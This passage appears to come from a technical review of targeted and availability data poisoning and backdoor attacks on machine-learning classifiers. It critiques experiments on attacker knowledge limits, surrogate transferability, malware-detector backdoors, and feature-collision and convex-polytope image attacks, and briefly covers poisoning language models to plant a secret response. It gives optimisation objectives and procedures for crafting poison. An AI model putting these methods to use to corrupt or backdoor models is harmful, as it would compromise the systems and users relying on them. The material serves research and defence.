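With 100 attacks per setting, a measured success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Measured success on images ranged from 62% to 78% across the eleven settings, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.6 points if the true success rate were the same in every setting, so the image results are compatible with none of the limits having any effect. If the researchers used the same 100 targets throughout, chance would cause less variation, and there could be a small real effect. A drop as large as the one on Drebin would have been obvious even with 100 targets.

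This weakens the paper's claim that limited leverage made the image attack more successful. Suciu and colleagues suggest that discarding some of the changed pixels makes the poisoned images less conspicuous as a group and therefore more effective. But attackers who could change 25% or 50% of the image did no better than the fully informed attacker, and the eight-point gain at 75% is within the margin of error. A safer conclusion is that an attacker who can change only a quarter of the image loses little or no effectiveness.

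Cropping is also a mild way to hide features, because the subject of a photograph is usually near the middle. Suciu and colleagues infer that the outer regions are less specific to a particular image. They give the example of an attacker who does not know whether a self-driving car's camera has a wide or narrow angle. That attacker still sees most of what matters, whereas the Drebin attacker lost features of unknown importance. The difference between the two applications may therefore be due as much to what the researchers hid as to the type of model.

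In these rows, attackers with cropped images used about eight poison images per successful attack, compared with 18 for the fully informed attacker, yet the victim misclassified the target about as often. The paper does not explain this result. Presumably the cropped-image surrogates misclassified the target after fewer poison images, as on Drebin, but here that smaller number was enough for the real victim to misclassify it too.

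The choice of targets affects all of these averages. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises the common practice of averaging success over randomly selected targets, because it mixes easy and hard ones. The paper predicts a target's difficulty from how consistently a model classifies it correctly during clean training. For targets the model was very confident about, average attack success was as low as 47% in some classes. StingRay's image network was right only 78% of the time, so its 100 targets probably included many that were close to a decision boundary. Missing knowledge might reduce an attacker's success more on harder targets, and an average would not show this.

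### Training data that the victim does not have

More data sometimes appeared to hurt the attacker. Actual success fell from 69% to 62% when the attacker's partly independent data set grew from 45,000 to 50,000 images. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a poison sample gets support from the clean base instance it was made from. An attacker with more outside data is more likely to pick a base that the victim does not have, which weakens the poison. The explanation is plausible, but a seven-point difference between two sets of 100 attacks is weak evidence for it.

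The Drebin experiments are a better test because their margin of error is only about two points. An attacker with 8,514 of the victim's own apps succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 21% for an attacker with 8,514 other apps. If both had launched every attack, the rates would have been 27% and 24%. Having the same clean samples as the victim therefore seems to help only modestly. The amount of data mattered more, since success rose from 27% to 50% when the attacker had all of the victim's apps.

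The row with 43,865 other apps needs some caution, because the surrogate may have been trained on the targets. Those apps and the victim's 85,148 add up to 129,013. This is Drebin's total if its 5,560 malicious apps come on top of the 123,453, although Suciu and colleagues describe them as part of that number. The attacker therefore seems to have trained on all the data that the researchers held back from the victim, and the researchers chose the targets from the same data. If they did not first remove each target, the surrogate learned that the target was malicious, which would make the surrogate harder to poison. That could explain why only 36% of attacks worked on the surrogate when 39% would have worked on the victim.

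### Two limits at once

A real attacker is likely to face several limits at once. Suciu and colleagues combined two limits only in the Drebin leverage rows, where they also varied the number of known apps. The effect of leverage alone is the difference in results between the two attackers who knew all the apps.

| Apps known to the attacker | All features modifiable | Manifest only |
|---|---|---|
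| 85,148 | 50% | 32% |
| 8,514 | 27% | 16% |

Losing 90% of the apps cut the success rate from 50% to 27%, a factor of 0.54, and losing the code features cut it from 50% to 32%, a factor of 0.64. If the two effects were independent, an attacker with both limits would succeed about 17% of the time (0.50 × 0.54 × 0.64). The measured rate was 16%. Four numbers are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that moderate limits together reduce the success rate sharply. By the same calculation, an attacker who also knew only 60% of the features would succeed about 4% of the time, though Suciu and colleagues did not test this.

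### The same limits on an evasion attack

For comparison, Suciu and colleagues applied the same kinds of limits to JSMA, the evasion method they had adapted for StingRay's images. The victim was a three-layer network for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They reported perceived and potential success for 100 attacks per setting.

| Limit | Attacker | Perceived | Potential |
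|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full knowledge | 80% | 80% |
| Features | Sees about a third of each image | 67% | 3% |
| Features | Sees 62% | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Shallower network | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm | Narrower network | 82% | 20% |
| Instances | 35,000 of 50,000 images | 93% | 18% |
| Instances | 45,000 images, some not the victim's | 90% | 18% |
| Instances | 50,000 images, some not the victim's | 96% | 19% |
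| Leverage | Can change 18% of each image | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage | Can change 41% | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage | Can change 62% | 80% | 80% |

Suciu and colleagues conclude that feature secrecy did most to reduce the evasion attack's success. Attackers with hidden features had some of the lowest success rates, but most of the loss came from having to train a separate network. Every attacker who had to do so succeeded at most 20% of the time, whatever they lacked. Hiding features reduced this further, from about 19% to 7% or 3%, while using a shallower network alone reduced it to 10%. The attacker who saw 62% of each image lost only a three-pixel border. MNIST's digits occupy a box of about 20 × 20 pixels near the middle, so that attacker could see practically the whole digit, and a lack of information about the image can hardly explain the failure.

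The leverage rows have a different flaw. Perceived success was 80% in all three, so the attacker apparently designed the changes without knowing that some would be discarded. An attacker who knew the limit could have concentrated on the pixels where changes would be kept.

These rates are also much lower than those Papernot and colleagues reported earlier, which exceeded 80% for evasion attacks without knowledge of the victim. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how Papernot's attacker built a training set, generating samples in a deliberate pattern and querying the victim for labels. This made the surrogate a closer copy of the victim.

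The poisoning and evasion results are not directly comparable, even though StingRay's 63% to 71% with cropped images is far higher than the 3% and 7% for evasion. The poisoning experiments used CIFAR-10 and a network that was right 78% of the time, while the evasion experiments used MNIST and a network that was right 99% of the time. StingRay also always aimed for the label that the surrogate ranked second most likely. A fair comparison would use the same images, network and choice of labels for both attacks.

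### Later tests on malware detectors

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic later study. Its attacker plants a backdoor triggered by a combination of feature values. The attacker chooses this combination using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. The main target was a LightGBM model, which consists of many decision trees, trained on 600,000 Windows programs from the EMBER data set, each described by 2,351 features.

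Success rates below give the share of previously detected malware that the classifier labelled harmless once the trigger was added. Poisoned samples made up 1% of the training data.

| Attacker | Success on LightGBM |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge, any feature | over 97% |
| Surrogate of a different type (a neural network) | about 82% |
| 17 modifiable features, victim available only for queries | 55% |
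| 17 modifiable features, surrogate of a different type | 45% |
| 17 modifiable features, different surrogate, 20% of the data, stealthier trigger | 11% |

An attacker who could change any feature lost only about four points when limited to 20% of the training data. Limiting which features the attacker could change mattered more. Severi and colleagues could reliably change only 17 features without breaking a program or causing conflicts between features, and this roughly halved the attack's success. Doubling the poison to 2% brought success back to about the level of the unrestricted attack.

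The 11% overstates the effect of combining the limits, because the attacker also switched to a trigger designed to resemble ordinary harmless programs. In the paper's tests of defences, an attacker using that trigger achieved only 17% even with full knowledge and the same 17 features. The missing knowledge therefore accounts for about six points of the drop, and the choice of trigger accounts for most of the rest. With 4% poison, the weak attacker reached about 40%.

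Severi and colleagues also attacked Drebin. They built a surrogate from 991 of the more than 545,000 features, and changed only permissions and hardware components in the manifest. With 2% poison, the backdoor worked on about 57% of malware. The surrogate used only 0.2% of the features, whereas StingRay had a 3% success rate with 20% of them. Unlike StingRay's attacker, this one could see all the features and selected the most informative ones, so which features stay hidden may matter more than how many. The two attacks are not directly comparable, though, because a backdoor attacker can also edit the malware itself and this one used much more poison.

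*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) tested two of the FAIL limits on Android apps, using a backdoor that protects only one chosen family of malware. With full knowledge and poison making up 0.1% of the training data, the attack succeeded on 93% to 98% of malware in the three families studied closely. The victim model had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and an attacker who guessed 32 or 2,048 neurons still succeeded on 90% to 99%. When the attacker had only 10% of the training data, the success rates for the three families were 95%, 75% and 49%. With 20% of the data, they were 93%, 78% and 91%. As with StingRay, guessing the wrong architecture had little effect on success, while the effect of missing data varied between families.

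The data set can affect an attack's success as much as the attacker's knowledge does. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) re-tested attacks like those Severi and colleagues designed, with full knowledge and 1% poison. Triggers made of rare feature values succeeded 78% of the time on EMBER data from 2018 but only 16% of the time on data from 2024. This 62-point fall is larger than any that Severi and colleagues measured by removing a single component of the attacker's knowledge. The attack recovered, with success rates of 98% and 99%, when the attacker placed the trigger in harmless programs that resembled malware instead of random ones. Utomo and colleagues worked only with lists of features and did not build working programs. Still, their results show that a success rate from one data set is a poor guide to how much a given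 limit on the attacker will reduce success on another.

### Feature knowledge in newer work

Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker always knew which features the victim used, and they left weaker attackers for future research. Most researchers still make the same assumption. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attackers into white-, grey- and black-box according to what they know about the architecture, parameters and training data, without a separate category for features. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes its attacker as having "limited knowledge", although the attacker knows the training data, features, model and objective, and is unaware only of the defence.

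Image attacks have gone further in doing without other kinds of knowledge. According to *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned training data, the Gradient Matching attack needs the victim's architecture and training procedure but not its final weights. Another attack, Narcissus, needs no knowledge of the victim's training set and builds its surrogate from public images of other kinds. Neither attack limits which pixels the attacker can see.

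The closest later counterpart to StingRay's hidden features is *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023), which planted backdoors in systems that detect malicious traffic. The attacker could pick the trigger without any access to the victim, by training a decision tree on a small private data set. On average this worked at least as well as SHAP, which requires many queries to the victim. The attack succeeded about 70% of the time against a neural network that used ordinary traffic statistics.

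The researchers then replaced the victim's traffic statistics with features derived from the raw connections by an auto-encoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct data. The attack succeeded 7% of the time with 1% poison, 17% with 2%, 41% with 5% and 63% with 10%. This supports the finding that unfamiliar features can defeat an attack, but it also suggests that an attacker can compensate with much more poison, which the StingRay experiments did not allow. The test does not isolate the effect of hidden features, because the new victim also grouped connections differently and the researchers tried several trigger sizes before choosing one that worked. A real attacker could not do that without access to the victim.

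An attacker may also be able to avoid choosing features. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) tried to make Android malware detectors flag a particular harmless app. They copied the app, inserted extra function calls into each copy and hid in it a small file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious. The engines labelled the copies as malware, and detectors trained on these copies then flagged the original app. Poisoning 0.015% of the training data was enough, and in some configurations the attack needed only five copies. It worked on detectors with three different sets of features, including Drebin's.

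A copy carries nearly all of the target's features, whether or not the attacker knows them, so keeping the features secret should offer less protection against this attack than against StingRay. Feature knowledge still matters, though. Lan and colleagues put the malicious file in an app's resource folder because all three feature extractors ignore that folder. A detector with a secret feature that recorded the folder's contents could learn to associate the malicious label with the hidden file and not flag the original app.

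## Why a poison sample made for one model works on another

Suciu and colleagues measured how much less successful an attacker is when part of their knowledge is missing, but did not explain why poison built on one model works on another. Demontis and colleagues derived an explanation from the two models' gradients. To a first approximation, the damage from a transferred attack is the victim model's sensitivity to poison multiplied by how closely its gradient aligns with that of the surrogate, the model used to build the poison. Demontis and colleagues tested this on availability poisoning.

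### The gradient that links poison to parameters

Training sets a model's parameters w, such as the weights of a linear SVM, to minimise an objective 𝓛. This objective is usually the error on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty, called regularisation, keeps the model from fitting every detail of the data. Demontis and colleagues therefore describe strongly regularised models as low-complexity and weakly regularised ones as high-complexity.

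The attacker has training data D_tr and separate validation data D_val, and wants to find the poison sample x, with label y, that does the most damage:

maximise over x: L(D_val, w\*), where w\* minimises 𝓛(D_tr ∪ {(x, y)}, w).

This is the two-level problem in symbols, where L is the trained model's average loss on clean validation data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker replaces L with the loss on a single target, measured against the label the attacker wants, and minimises that loss.

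Demontis and colleagues solve the problem by gradient ascent. The attacker starts with an ordinary sample, then repeatedly makes the small change that would raise L fastest and retrains the surrogate. If a change breaks a rule, for example by pushing a pixel outside its valid range, the algorithm moves the sample to the nearest permitted point. The attacker can optimise several poison samples one at a time.

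The difficult step is working out how L depends on x. The poison sample is not in the validation data, so for most models it affects L only by changing w\*. The chain rule gives

∇ₓL = (∂w\*/∂x)ᵀ ∇_wL.

The last factor is easy to calculate. For the first, Demontis and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of 𝓛 with respect to w is zero once training has reached its minimum. It must be zero again after the attacker moves x and the model retrains. Differentiating this condition gives

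(∂w\*/∂x)ᵀ = −(∇ₓ∇_w𝓛)(∇²_w𝓛)⁻¹.

The first bracket measures how much a small change in the poison sample changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The second is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, and measures how far the parameters move in response, given that the other training data and the regularisation limit the movement.

A model with one parameter shows how regularisation reduces an attacker's influence. Suppose the parameter w estimates the average of n numbers by minimising ½Σ(w − xᵢ)² + ½λw², where λ sets the strength of the regularisation. The second derivative is n + λ, so if an attacker raises one of the numbers by 1, w rises by 1/(n + λ). With ten numbers, w rises by 0.1 without regularisation and by half as much, 0.05, when λ = 10. In an SVM, the gradient is proportional to the poison sample's coefficient α, whose upper limit C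 is small when regularisation is strong.

### The bound on a transferred attack

Suppose the attacker can move the poison sample by a vector δ of length at most ε. Let g be the victim's gradient ∇ₓL, and ĝ the same gradient calculated on the surrogate. For a small movement, the victim's loss rises by approximately δᵀg. The attacker doesn't know g and therefore moves the full distance along ĝ, so δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting this gives

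ΔL ≈ ε ĝᵀg/‖ĝ‖ = ε · S · R ≤ ε · S,

where S = ‖g‖ is the size of the victim's input gradient and R = ĝᵀg/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. (These are numbers, unrelated to the training set S and the readable features R in the FAIL model.) R is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If R is negative, the attack lowers the victim's loss. The right-hand side, ε · S, is the increase that a white-box attacker would achieve.

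For example, let the victim's gradient be (4, 3), which has length 5, and let ε = 0.5.

| Gradient the attacker uses | Change to the sample | R | Increase in the victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), the victim's own | (0.4, 0.3) | 1 | 2.5 |
| (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| (4, −3) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.28 | 0.7 |

The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A surrogate can therefore be a poor classifier and still be useful to an attacker. The length of the victim's gradient does matter. If stronger regularisation shrank it to (0.8, 0.6), a fifth of its length in the same direction, all three increases would also fall to a fifth.

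Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, V, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker trains it on different samples from the same source. If V is high, the attacker may climb a peak in the surrogate's loss that exists only because of its particular training data, and the victim's loss may have no such peak. V describes how reliable the attacker's search is and does not appear in the bound, while S and R describe the effect of a single small step.

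S and V can be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm, so a linear SVM with a larger S than a neural network is not necessarily more vulnerable. R can be compared across surrogates of any kind, but an attacker cannot calculate R without seeing the victim's gradient.

### Poisoned digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks. The first was to tell handwritten eights from nines in MNIST, with 500 training images, 1,000 validation images and 1,000 test images. They added up to 125 poison images, or 20% of the enlarged training set, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The second was to tell one person (530 photographs) from five others (758 photographs in total) in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of photographs of famous people. The training, validation and test sets had 300 photographs each, again with ten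 splits.

They attacked four kinds of model, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Three were linear: an SVM, logistic regression and a ridge classifier, which minimises squared error. The fourth was an SVM with an RBF kernel, which can draw a curved boundary. The table gives percentage test errors under white-box attack, with the weakly regularised version first.

| Victim | Digits, 5% poison | Digits, 20% | Faces, 5% | Faces, 20% |
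|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30 / 6 | 34 / 9 | 27 / 19 | 44 / 30 |
| Logistic regression | 24 / 9 | 31 / 28 | 37 / 31 | 44 / 43 |
| Ridge classifier | 15 / 12 | 32 / 32 | 40 / 32 | 44 / 39 |
| RBF SVM | 21 / 5 | 37 / 14 | 34 / 18 | 46 / 28 |

Without poison, the errors were 3% to 5% on digits and 13% to 17% on faces. An error of 44% on faces is higher than the 41% that a classifier would get if it never recognised the person.

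With 5% poison, the strongly regularised version did better in every row and had the smaller S, as the theory predicts. But the protection depends on the model and the amount of poison. With 20% poison on digits, the ridge classifier lost all of this protection and logistic regression lost nearly all of it, while both kinds of SVM kept most of it.

Demontis and colleagues checked the 5% results with a binomial test, which counts how often one version beat the other across the ten splits. The difference was significant for all four models on digits and for all but logistic regression on faces, where the p-value was 0.10. With ten splits, the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the same version wins at least nine times, and eight wins give about 0.11. The result for logistic regression is therefore weak evidence that regularisation made no difference, especially as the average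 errors were 37% and 31%.

These experiments fixed the regularisation in advance, which an owner need not do. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) let the owner choose the regularisation strength, λ, using a small set of trusted data, and gave the attacker full knowledge of this procedure. The chosen λ rose with the number of poison samples and weakened the attack. They conclude that fixing λ makes learning algorithms look more fragile than they are. Setting λ too high reduces accuracy when there is no attack, so an owner can't just choose the strongest regularisation. The benefit also depends on having data the attacker has not touched.

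### Which surrogates worked best

Demontis and colleagues found that the best surrogates for poisoning were generally those with a level of regularisation similar to the victim's. In evasion attacks, by contrast, strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, whatever the victim. They recommend that a poisoner try to find out how strongly the victim model is regularised. This fits the StingRay experiments on Drebin, where an attacker with different SVM settings could still have achieved nearly full success by launching every attack.

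Their detailed results on digits suggest that the rule depends on the amount of poison. With 5% poison, the best surrogate for each of the eight victims had the same level of regularisation as the victim, counting one tie. With 20%, this was true of only five victims, and the best surrogate for all six linear victims was a strongly regularised logistic or ridge model, even when the victim was weakly regularised. Demontis and colleagues mention these two surrogates as exceptions, but they were the best choice against most victims at 20% poison.

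On digits, the strength of the surrogate's regularisation also made a statistically significant difference for all four learning algorithms, but the direction varied. Weakly regularised SVMs were better surrogates than strongly regularised ones, with average victim errors of 11% against 6% for linear SVMs and 13% against 10% for RBF SVMs. Strongly regularised surrogates were better for logistic regression (17% against 13%) and ridge classifiers (17% against 15%). A low V does not always help, since the better SVM surrogates had the higher V.

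On the face data, the surrogate's regularisation had no significant effect for any algorithm (p = 0.75 for the linear SVM, 0.21 for logistic regression, 0.75 for the ridge classifier and 0.11 for the RBF SVM). Demontis and colleagues suggest that this is because the training sets were small. The average errors differed by at most three percentage points, so even a larger experiment might have found little of practical importance.

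Some surrogate attacks did more damage than white-box ones, which the bound appears to rule out. In the published error rates, this happened in 15 of the 64 combinations of surrogate and victim on digits with 20% poison. The gap was largest for the strongly regularised linear SVM, whose error rose to 9% under the white-box attack and to 26% with poison built on a strongly regularised logistic model. On faces, the same two attacks raised its error to 30% and 41%.

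A white-box attack can be weaker than a transferred one because it follows the victim's own gradient and can stop at a local maximum, whereas the loss of a smoother surrogate may lead the attacker to a higher one. The bound compares single steps from the same starting point, so it does not limit what a long search can find. A white-box success rate is therefore an upper bound only if the attacker's optimiser works well.

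R also predicted transfer much less well for poisoning than for evasion. Demontis and colleagues divided the victim's error under a surrogate attack by its error under a white-box attack, and compared this ratio with R. The correlation was 0.91 for evasion on digits and 0.69 for evasion on Drebin, but only 0.31 for poisoning on both digits and faces. The squared correlations imply that R accounts for about 83% of the variation for evasion on digits, but only 10% for poisoning. The choice of ratio may be partly responsible. With 10% poison, the strongly regularised linear SVM had an error of 7% under white-box attack and 4% with no attack. A surrogate attack that did nothing would therefore score 0.57, as if it had achieved more than half of the white-box effect.

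Demontis and colleagues also tried their poison on models they could not attack directly. Random forests barely changed, with errors of 5% to 6% on digits even at 20% poison. The error of neural networks reached at most 12%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such models have enough capacity to memorise odd samples without changing how they classify the rest. Poison built on strongly regularised surrogates was visibly distorted, which would make it easier for a flexible model to treat it as an exception.

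### Hidden features and long paths

The theory assumes that the attacker knows all the features, so it can't fully explain why StingRay failed when Drebin's features were hidden. Part of the reason is that the attacker can't choose changes to features it can't see. For example, if the victim's gradient is (4, 3) and the attacker can see only the first feature, the best available change is (0.5, 0), which raises the loss by 2.0 instead of the 2.5 possible with both features. That reduction is small compared with what happened on Drebin. But a surrogate that lacks features also learns different weights for the ones it has, so its gradient can point the wrong way even among the visible features.

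The linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, or for models whose loss curves little. Newer work on evasion suggests that this limit matters in practice. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) used eight pairs of image classifiers to test whether an attack transfers better if it randomly resizes the image as it runs. The change in the attack's success matched the change in average gradient alignment along the attack's whole path in all eight pairs, but matched the change in alignment at the unmodified image in none. A poisoner also makes many steps, and retrains between them, so R at the starting point may be misleading for the same reason. Nobody appears to have repeated this test for poisoning.

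Another evasion study, *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), found no useful relationship between alignment and damage (correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). Those figures correspond to only about six pairs of models, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. The paper also attributes the result to the surrogate's poor fit, which created false differences in damage.

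Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make poison less dependent on the exact surrogate, in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*. They studied recommender systems, where an attacker creates fake users to promote certain products or films. An existing attack raised the chosen films' hit rate by 32% on its surrogate but by only 16% to 22% on three other models. Their method adds a third level to the problem:

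minimise over the poison: the maximum of L_atk(θ\* + Δ) over all ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, where θ\* minimises the training loss.

Here L_atk is low when the attack succeeds, θ\* is the surrogate's trained parameters and Δ is a small change to them. At each step, the algorithm changes the surrogate's parameters in the direction that most weakens the attack, then adjusts the fake users to make the attack work better on this altered model. Poison that works on all models close to the surrogate should be less sensitive to the exact parameters the victim learns.

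Xie and colleagues found that this improved transfer on three data sets. Their theoretical argument starts from the attack's performance against the worst case among all well-trained victims, since its average performance can be no worse than that. But the algorithm searches only close to the surrogate's parameters. A victim with a different structure may not correspond to any point there, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

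### Deep networks

In 2019, Demontis and colleagues called efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem. The formula with the inverse matrix assumes that training reaches a well-defined minimum, but a neural network's loss has no single minimum. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) avoided the formula by calculating the exact gradient backwards through every step of training. Storing every step would take too much memory, so their algorithm saves a few and reruns the training between them to recover the rest.

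The exact gradient was of little use at first because it was often infinite with standard training. Tiny changes to the data could change the trained model abruptly. Engstrom and colleagues had to make the training smoother, for example by having the network average neighbouring values instead of taking the largest, and by scaling down its final output. When an attacker then replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the network's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point.

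This smoothed network is in effect a surrogate, since a real victim would have no reason to use it. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard network on the same poison, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage carried over. The result supports the earlier explanation that a smooth surrogate can help an attacker find poison they would miss by using the victim's own rugged loss. But this was an easy test of transferability, because the attacker knew the training set and nearly all of the victim's design.

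Many researchers still use the approximate formula to estimate the influence of individual training samples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that these estimates can be a poor guide to what happens when a language model trains on changed data, and that an earlier poisoning attack based on them worked reliably only on image models. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), influence scores from at least one other model always selected more effective poison than scores from the victim's own language model. Similarly, attacks built on some of Demontis and colleagues' surrogates beat white-box attacks.

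*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) provides more direct evidence that different models respond to data in similar ways. The researchers trained language models of several sizes on ten collections of text. A change of data that raised or lowered the loss of a model with 760 million parameters usually did the same to one with 57 million, trained with 175 times less computing power. This held even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less computing power, matched the large model less reliably on two of the six tests. All the data was clean and the changes affected whole collections, so the study doesn't show that a few crafted samples would transfer as well.

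A larger surrogate may be better still. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted a secret response in language models and calculated the probability of the victim's behaviour without the poison. For a victim with 135 million parameters, this probability was about 8 in 10,000 with a surrogate of the same size and about 3 in 100 billion with one ten times larger. The larger surrogate therefore worked better than one that matched the victim's complexity, although complexity here was measured by number of parameters rather than regularisation.

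### From average damage to a single target

Demontis and colleagues' S measures how much a poison sample can raise the average loss, but a targeted poisoner needs to change one prediction. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* proposes a measure for this, the poisoning distance. It is the smallest η for which a model with parameters w − ηg gives the target the attacker's label, where w is the clean model's parameters and g is the gradient of the loss for that label. A large distance means the attacker has to change the model a lot.

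The paper also calculates, for each target, the minimum share of poison needed to make the altered parameters a stable result of training, though reaching that share does not guarantee success. Both measures can be calculated without running an attack, and both predicted which combinations of target and label were hard to attack.

A white-box attack on 900 combinations of aeroplane picture and false label succeeded 79% of the time on average, but the success rate varied widely between combinations. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of them and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17%. The bound of Demontis and colleagues is probably least informative for this last group, because the attacker has to move the model far beyond the region where a linear approximation holds.

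## Attacks designed against several surrogate models at once

Poison built on a single surrogate is less effective the less that surrogate resembles the victim. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers attacking image classifiers tried to reduce this dependence, mostly by looking for poison images that would work on many networks at once. Their success rates were measured on small classifiers of that period and are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still cite the attacks, for example in the 2026 defence paper *SAGE*.

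### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, developed the idea behind StingRay's image attack. Let f(x) be the values that a network calculates for image x in its last hidden layer, known as the image's features. To make the victim classify a picture t of a fish as a dog, the attacker starts from a picture b of a dog and solves

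minimise over x: ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the original, so that a person still labels it "dog". β sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that reduces the first term and a step that moves the image back towards b.

This attack suits transfer learning, in which the victim freezes a network that someone else trained and trains only a new output layer. Because the frozen layers don't change, the poison's features stay close to the target's. An output layer that learns to label the poison "dog" will usually label the target fish "dog" as well.

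The attacker in these experiments knew the frozen network but not the victim's training data. One poison image among about 1,800 training images was enough for each of the 1,099 targets, and test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that the task made this easy. The output layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison.

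A single poison image failed when the victim retrained all the layers. Retraining corrected the flaw in the early layers that the poison exploited, so the poison's features moved back to its own class while the target's did not move. The attack then needed about 50 poison images made from different base images, each with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. It succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials in which the target was a bird and the desired label was "dog".

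Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision attack and StingRay both poisoned less than 0.1% of the training set. Shafahi and colleagues contrasted their figure with 12.5% or more for StingRay, but that is the poisoned share of each training batch. The actual advantage of feature collision is that the attacker does not have to control what goes into a batch.

A collision in one network may be absent in another because the attack relies on small pixel changes that have a large effect on one particular set of weights. A network with different weights responds to different patterns, and may still place the altered dog among the other dogs. Zhu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to demand a collision in every one of m surrogates. For k poison images p₁ to pₖ, the attacker minimises

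Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖φᵢ(pⱼ) − φᵢ(t)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²,

where φᵢ(x) stands for the features of x in surrogate i. Dividing by ‖φᵢ(t)‖² stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum.

Each poison image has to match hundreds or thousands of feature values in every surrogate, which is difficult. As a result, the optimiser often drew parts of the target into the poison. In one example, a fish's tail became visible in a picture of a hook, which a human labeller might notice. Even a good match in all the surrogates did not ensure a match in the victim model.

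### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues instead proposed the convex polytope attack, which has a weaker requirement. It aims to place the target's features inside a shape called a convex polytope, whose corners are the outermost of the poisons' features. The polytope consists of all convex combinations of the poisons' features, which are weighted averages whose weights are never negative and add up to 1.

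The reason is that if the target is a convex combination of the poisons, every linear classifier (such as a network's output layer) that gives all the poisons one label also gives the target that label. This is guaranteed only when the target is a convex combination of the poisons.

Suppose a network has only two features, and two poisons have the features (0, 2) and (2, 0). A target at (1, 1) is halfway between them. A linear classifier calculates the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and chooses the label by its sign. The poisons' scores are 2w₂ + b and 2w₁ + b, and the target's score, w₁ + w₂ + b, is their average. If both poisons' scores are positive, the target's score must be positive too.

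Placing a poison close to the target gives no such guarantee. A single poison at (1, 0.8) is only 0.2 from the target, while the other two are each 1.4 away, but a classifier with the boundary x₂ = 0.9 would separate it from the target. If the target were outside the polytope, at (1.2, 1.2), the line x₁ + x₂ = 2.2 would separate it from both original poisons.

The proposition protects the attacker from uncertainty about the output layer, but not about the features. The target has to be inside the polytope in the victim's own feature space, which the attacker cannot see. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to surround it in all the surrogates:

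minimise over the poisons and weights: ½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

For each surrogate i, the weights cᵢⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. No pixel value may differ from the base instance by more than ε. The weights can vary between surrogates, so the target may be near one corner of the polytope in one network and near a different corner in another. The algorithm finds the best weights for each surrogate, takes one gradient step on the poison images, and trims any pixel change that exceeds ε. It repeats these steps up to 4,000 times.

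Memory limits how many surrogates an attacker can use, so Zhu and colleagues used dropout to vary the ones they had. At each step, dropout switches off each neuron with probability p and multiplies the output of the remaining neurons by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. Each surrogate thus behaves like a slightly different network at every step, and the poison cannot depend on any particular neuron. In the example they plotted, dropout reduced the attack's loss on the victim more for the convex polytope than for feature collision.

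### Results by victim network

Zhu and colleagues trained the surrogates and the victims on 48,000 images from CIFAR-10. They then trained each victim further on 500 other images, including five poisoned pictures of ships. The attack succeeded if the victim classified a chosen picture of a frog as a ship. They tested the attack on 50 frog pictures, one at a time.

For victims that retrained only the output layer, the attacker used 18 surrogates: six architectures, each with three dropout rates. The eight victims were newly trained networks of the same six architectures and two others, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. For victims that retrained every layer, the attacker used 12 surrogates of four architectures.

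| What the victim retrained | Victim network | Success of the convex polytope attack |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | All eight | Near or above 50% for most |
| All layers, attack on last hidden layer only | ResNet50, an architecture among the surrogates | 0% |
| All layers, attack on last hidden layer only | ResNet18, not among the surrogates | Highest of the eight, though the average was close to zero |
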